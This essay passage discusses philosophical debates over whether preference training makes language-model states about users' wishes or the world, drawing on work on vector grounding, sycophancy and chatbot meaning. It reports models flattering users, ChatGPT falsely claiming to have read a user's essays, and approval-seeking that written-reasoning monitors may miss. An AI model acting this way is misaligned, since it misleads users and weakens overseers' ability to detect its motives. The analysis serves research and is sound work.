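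Lindsey also reports that newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A judge who reads a model's written reasoning may therefore find no sign that it chose a response to win approval. The Anthropic team now prioritizes monitoring activations, where such a motive might still be detectable.

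## Whether feedback gives a model's states and words meaning

Using probes, Kwon found a state that varied with what senders wanted, even in base models. But smoke varies with fire without being about fire, and the state might vary with people's wishes without being about those wishes. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training on human feedback can make a model's states about things, rather than merely correlated with them.

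Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. A language model works with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but if it learns only from text, it seems to face a similar problem, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call the vector grounding problem. They ask whether any of a model's internal states are about the world, regardless of how people interpret them.

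Researchers also use "grounding" for links from a word to stored images or movements, to other words, or to a database, and for the way speakers establish shared understanding. The grounding acts that Shaikh and colleagues counted are of this last kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these kinds of grounding solves Harnad's problem, which they think concerns referential grounding, the relation by which a state is about something in the world. Linking "dog" to a stored picture, for example, doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs.

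### The argument from feedback

The main argument has three premises:

1. An internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information.
2. The world shapes what people write, so states learned from text can carry indirect information about the world.
3. Preference training rewards accurate answers, so it selects states for carrying information about the things those answers concern.
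4. Therefore, some internal states of preference-trained models are about things in the world.

The first premise comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by its function. These theories require selection because a state that is about something must be able to misrepresent it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a state in a frog's brain that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies or bees and could never be mistaken. But if evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and a frog that responds to a bee has made an error.

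In support of the second premise, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium. They can still think about it because they learned of it from others, and a model learns about it from people's writing in much the same way. The comparison is imperfect because people have had direct contact with many other things, while a model trained only on text depends on others for everything.

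Feedback matters to the third premise. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token in a text. In preference training, developers also ask raters to favour honest and accurate answers, and an answer's accuracy depends on the world. Suppose a state in a model distinguishes capital cities from other cities, and training keeps it because it helps the model answer questions about capitals. On this theory, the state is about being a capital, so it misrepresents Sydney if it responds to Sydney as it does to Paris.

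Having such a state doesn't amount to understanding. Some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges, but they don't understand what an edge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the same of states in language models, and they explicitly leave open whether the models understand anything.

One objection is that this makes aboutness too easy. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post about the argument, Wojciech Kryszak notes that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. The theory may imply that a controller has a state about the temperature of a tank. That is less strange if aboutness is only one part of understanding, but then showing that a state is about something also shows less than it may seem to.

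Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, a model needs more than images or control of a robot for its states to be about the world. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, links words to images, but they see nothing in that training that selects its states for being right about the world. Connecting a language model to a robot helps only if the success or failure of the robot's actions affects the model's training. By the same reasoning, letting an assistant hear a user's tone of voice would not by itself give it states about what the user wants.

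### What prediction alone might select

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, but it developed an internal representation of the pieces' positions, and this representation affected its predictions. Tracking the board helps a network predict legal moves, so training to predict the next token may have selected the representation because it tracks the board.

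One could object that the network learned only how the written moves relate to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that pieces, positions and rules belong to the world of the game, not to the notation. Their reply is plausible for Othello, where the rules completely determine which moves are legal, but it is harder to extend to ordinary writing, which is less regular. They limit the suggestion to certain domains and consider it most plausible where the rules are formal.

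Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw a broader comparison between training and evolution. Training keeps changes to a network's weights that lower its loss, much as evolution keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. They conclude that training can give internal states functions, so AI systems can have representations even if representations require functions. If this is right, a model doesn't need feedback to have states that are about something, though feedback might change what they are about.

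Examples in a prompt might have a similar effect. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 several colour names with their numerical codes, then asked for the codes of other colours. The correct codes depend on the colours themselves, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the examples give the model a standard for getting the world right. That standard lasts only as long as the prompt, because the model's weights don't change.

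### Applying the argument to what users want

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss facts about the world in general and do not claim that models have states about users' intentions, but one can apply their argument to intentions. If a state carries information about what a user wants, and training kept it because this information helped the model give better responses, then the state is about what the user wants.

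Intentions are in one way an easier case than uranium. A user's intention helps cause the message that the model processes, so information about it doesn't have to pass through a long chain of other people's texts. The causal chain is similar when two people write each other letters.

Selection is harder to establish. Base models already had the state that Kwon found, so preference training did not create it. If prediction can select states for tracking writers' aims, the state may have been about those aims before any feedback. If prediction can't, the state could still have come to be about them later, provided that it persisted through preference training because it helped the model serve users. Nobody has shown that it persisted for this reason, and a state can also survive training because the training doesn't affect it.

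Even if preference training did select the state, it may have done so because the state tracks what raters would approve of. Stone and Stojnić note that reward models follow the aggregate preferences of crowd workers, not the attitudes of the current user. Suppose that in 100 training conversations, 60 users want praise and 40 want criticism, but the raters prefer praise for all of the first group and 10 of the second. A model that always gives users what they want produces the reply raters prefer in 90 conversations. A model that predicts the raters' preferences produces it in all 100, so training favours the second model.

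Training that rewards only approval could still give a model states about the user's wish. Evolution favours whatever helps frogs reproduce, but the frog's state is about flies, because it helps the frog reproduce by detecting them. Similarly, a network could predict approval by combining one state that tracks the user's wish with another that tracks raters' fondness for praise. The first state would then have the function of tracking the user's wish, because that is how it helps predict approval.

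The answer therefore depends on how a state contributed to earning the reward. *Making AI Intelligible*, an earlier book by Cappelen and Dever (2024), describes a related objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If all flies and only flies in a frog's surroundings are small, dark flying things, evolution cannot have favoured detecting one over the other. The frog's history then doesn't settle whether its state is about flies or small, dark flying things. What users want and what raters approve of are easier to tell apart because they sometimes differ in the training data, but where they differ, training rewards what raters approve of.

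Raters' judgements probably match the user's intent best on the requested task, which raters can read in the message, and worst on unstated goals, which they have to guess. Training on these judgements can select for model states that track the raters' guesses, but where a guess is wrong, it can hardly select for states that track the user's actual goal.

The same problem affects the original argument about accuracy. Raters reward answers that seem true to them, and the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study had trouble recognising convincing falsehoods. Training in which a program checks a calculation or runs code supports the third premise better, because a persuasive error doesn't earn the reward.

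Sycophancy could come from states that are about approval, or from states that are about what users want but are often wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals often react to harmless things as if they were predators, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. The animal's state is still about predators even if it is usually wrong.

A third possibility is that the states are about something people have no word for. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have partly or wholly "alien" contents, because training rewards different things from those that shaped human minds. The direction Holmov and colleagues found for malicious intent may be a mild example, since it seemed to capture something like general hostility. A state like that could help determine when a model refuses without matching any ordinary idea of what someone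 wants.

Millière and Buckner describe a test for errors of representation. Suppose, for example, that a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether a probe decodes the subject as plural from the model's internal state, and then change that state to singular. If the model then writes a singular verb, this is evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. The test assumes that researchers already have a theory of what the state is supposed to represent, so it can't replace the argument about selection.

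In Kwon's experiments, the models' states correctly indicated what the senders wanted, so the unwanted feedback is probably not an error of this kind. To find a mistaken representation, researchers would need messages that cause the state itself to indicate the wrong wish. It would be especially useful to test messages where the user wants one reply and raters would probably favour another, because the results would show whether the state indicates the user's wish or the raters' preference.

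### Objections to meaning from training history

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning could determine whether a model has content. Pretraining is responsible for most of what makes language models impressive. GPT-3, for example, outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks without any fine-tuning. People ask whether models mean anything because of this performance, so a comparatively minor later procedure seems an unlikely source of meaning.

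Grindrod also rejects the idea that pretraining gives a model's internal states content, because a model trained on an artificial language whose words referred to nothing could become just as good at predicting the next word. Grindrod concludes that models' internal states do not plausibly meet the conditions for having content of their own, but that the sentences models produce can be meaningful for other reasons.

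The objection about fine-tuning is weaker than it looks, because selection-based theories depend on what training selected a state for, not on how much computation the training used or how impressive the result was. Coelho Mollo and Millière also note that fine-tuning has become more central to what models can do since the first version of the argument. But the objection does show that these theories have an odd consequence. A state that worked exactly the same way before and after fine-tuning could gain content without changing. Defenders of the theories have to accept this, much as most people accept that a perfect forgery differs from a real banknote only in its history.

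In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in February 2026, focuses on the right one of the five notions of grounding, but rejects its solution. For Cojocariu, organisms achieve grounding when they encounter a world that matters to them, and simple animals do this without representing anything. Selection-based theories became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and any connection this has to the world comes from the human raters.

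A model that misreads a user loses nothing unless someone notices and training changes it, whereas a frog that snaps at specks of dirt goes hungry. This objection may be even more serious for intentions than for facts, because a rater can look up the capital of Spain but usually can't find out what a stranger meant. Still, the objection depends on what one thinks grounding is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a state can be right or wrong even if nothing matters to the system that has it, although something must matter to an organism for the organism to have a life or a point of view.

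Cojocariu also concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from very good mastery of language. If so, neither failures in conversation nor a perfect record of answering as users hoped would show whether an assistant's states are about what users want.

Harnad still thinks the senses are essential. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), he argues that a person can learn most words from descriptions, but only after learning to recognise enough categories directly, by trial and error with the senses and movement. As few as 1,000 words for these categories may be enough to define the rest of the language. A text-trained model has learned none of these categories through the senses and movement, however many definitions it has read.

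Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that this only links words to other representations, such as images. For intentions, an assistant can partly meet Harnad's requirement, since it can respond to requests and training can correct its mistakes. But this trial-and-error learning happens entirely in text, so it doesn't meet the requirement as Harnad states it.

A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, accepts that content depends on function but argues that function comes from present use instead of training history. A system has what the paper calls a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. Its parts then have functions insofar as they contribute to that purpose, even if nobody knows how they work. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form structures that resist cracking.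 The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function.

On this view, if people use an assistant to get help with what they want, and a state contributes to that help by carrying information about what they want, then the state is about what they want, regardless of what raters liked during training. The state wouldn't need any feedback to gain this content, so even a base model prompted to act as an assistant could have it. The paper argues that this view suits interpretability researchers, who usually want to know how a state contributes to a model's current work.

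But people can use the same system for different purposes. In its conversation with Guinzburg, ChatGPT also offered to write a letter she had not asked for. Stone and Stojnić see this offer as part of a design that keeps people talking. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot partly to hold people's attention, while its users want to finish their work. A state that tracks what flatters a user might serve the company's purpose and obstruct the user's. Even if both purposes count as functions, that doesn't settle which one determines what the state is about.

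### Whether a model means what it writes

A sentence can be about something even if no state inside the system that produced it is, so whether a model's sentences have meaning is a separate question. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays. The obvious criticism is that this was false, and only something with a meaning can be false. Stone and Stojnić use the conversation to show that critics of chatbots also rely on the chatbots' sentences having ordinary meanings.

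Three claims about chatbots cannot all be true: that their sentences are meaningful, that a sentence is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Bender and colleagues, who compared language models to parrots, deny that the sentences are meaningful. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the claim that chatbots lack intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires communicative intentions.

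Stone and Stojnić give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Someone with such an intention wants to convey a particular thing, but a reward model scores texts and might favour certain words whatever they convey. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A sycophantic chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. The "yes" seems to be there because it is pleasant, not because the chatbot means to agree.

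Intending to do something also usually involves committing to it and no longer considering incompatible options. It is unclear whether choosing highly rated text involves such a commitment. Finally, on Grice's account, a speaker intends to affect the hearer by getting the hearer to recognize that intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that anything in a reward for text corresponds to this. These are reasons for doubt but not proof, because what a model computes may be richer than what its training rewarded.

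Millière and Buckner also think it unclear whether models can form even the simpler intentions that some theories require for using a name. Saul Kripke held that a speaker who picks up the name "Aristotle" from others must intend to use it for the same person as they do. Millière and Buckner describe several proposed ways around this requirement. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name's reference.

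Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald suggest that a model's words inherit their meaning from the human writing it was trained on, but note that models can also invent names. They asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure, and it wrote about "Marion Starlight", a French revolutionary whose life matched Robespierre's. No earlier text could have given the name this meaning, so Lederman and Mahowald are willing to credit models with intentions if that best explains the models' behavior. Stone and Stojnić reply that a person could write the same passage while confusing Robespierre with someone else. They think the passage would still be about Robespierre, so the name's reference doesn't depend on the writer's intention.

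Stone and Stojnić argue that even the meaning of people's words doesn't depend on their intentions in the way many philosophers suppose. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the cat family, but accidentally says "rats", has said something false about rats without intending to use that word. On their view, a word gets its meaning from its history in a language, and a use of the word has that meaning if the process that produced it selected that word. They argue that models select words in this sense, because training on human text gives them internal patterns that distinguish, for instance, a tennis racket from a loud racket. Likewise, a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

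Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, based on a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Some people could add to what their community knew about Aristotle because they had met him, while others can only use the name and the information that goes with it. Everyone alive today is in the second group but can still refer to Aristotle. Grindrod thinks language models are in this group for every name they use. On this view, they depend on people who have had contact with the things named, but they can still use the names meaningfully.

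On either account, meaningful output is very weak evidence that a model understands its user. A chatbot's "I understand that you want a calmer tone" would mean the same thing if the chatbot sent it to every user, the way a company sends an automatic reply about refunds.

One of Stone and Stojnić's examples also helps explain how an assistant could follow a request without understanding the intention behind it. A doctor points to a room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor means Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch has stopped. A nurse who gives Jane the medication two hours later can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. The nurse acted on the public meaning of the doctor's words but not on what the doctor had in mind.

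Cappelen and Dever defend a much stronger view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). Stone and Stojnić report their claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, desires and the ability to make assertions. Cappelen and Dever argue that people make good sense of chatbots by describing them this way, and that philosophers should be slow to dismiss such descriptions. They also think theories of mind and language rely too heavily on how humans happen to work, since training data, error signals and design could connect a system's states to the world in other ways.

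If they are right, an assistant can understand or misunderstand a user in the ordinary sense. ChatGPT's false statements to Guinzburg would then have been lies or honest mistakes, depending on what it believed. On Stone and Stojnić's view, the statements were false, but it doesn't follow that anyone lied.

Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would consist of, or where Grice went wrong. Also, the usefulness of describing a system as if it understands may not show that it does. Saying that a chess program wants to trade queens is natural and can help people predict its moves, but many would hesitate to conclude that it wants anything. The inference is more convincing for a system that keeps track of what a user wants across very different tasks, explains it accurately and acts on it when the wording changes. Tests of representation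 and behaviour would then provide much of the evidence for Cappelen and Dever's view.

Understanding a user may not require a model to have communicative intentions. On Grice's account, the speaker must intend something and the hearer must recognise that intention, so an assistant that reads a request needs only the hearer's ability. People usually ask questions to find something out, but if an assistant writes "Do you want a summary, or the whole report with less padding?", the user can understand and answer the question even if the assistant intended nothing by it. The answer gives the assistant information about what the user wants, which it may or may not use.
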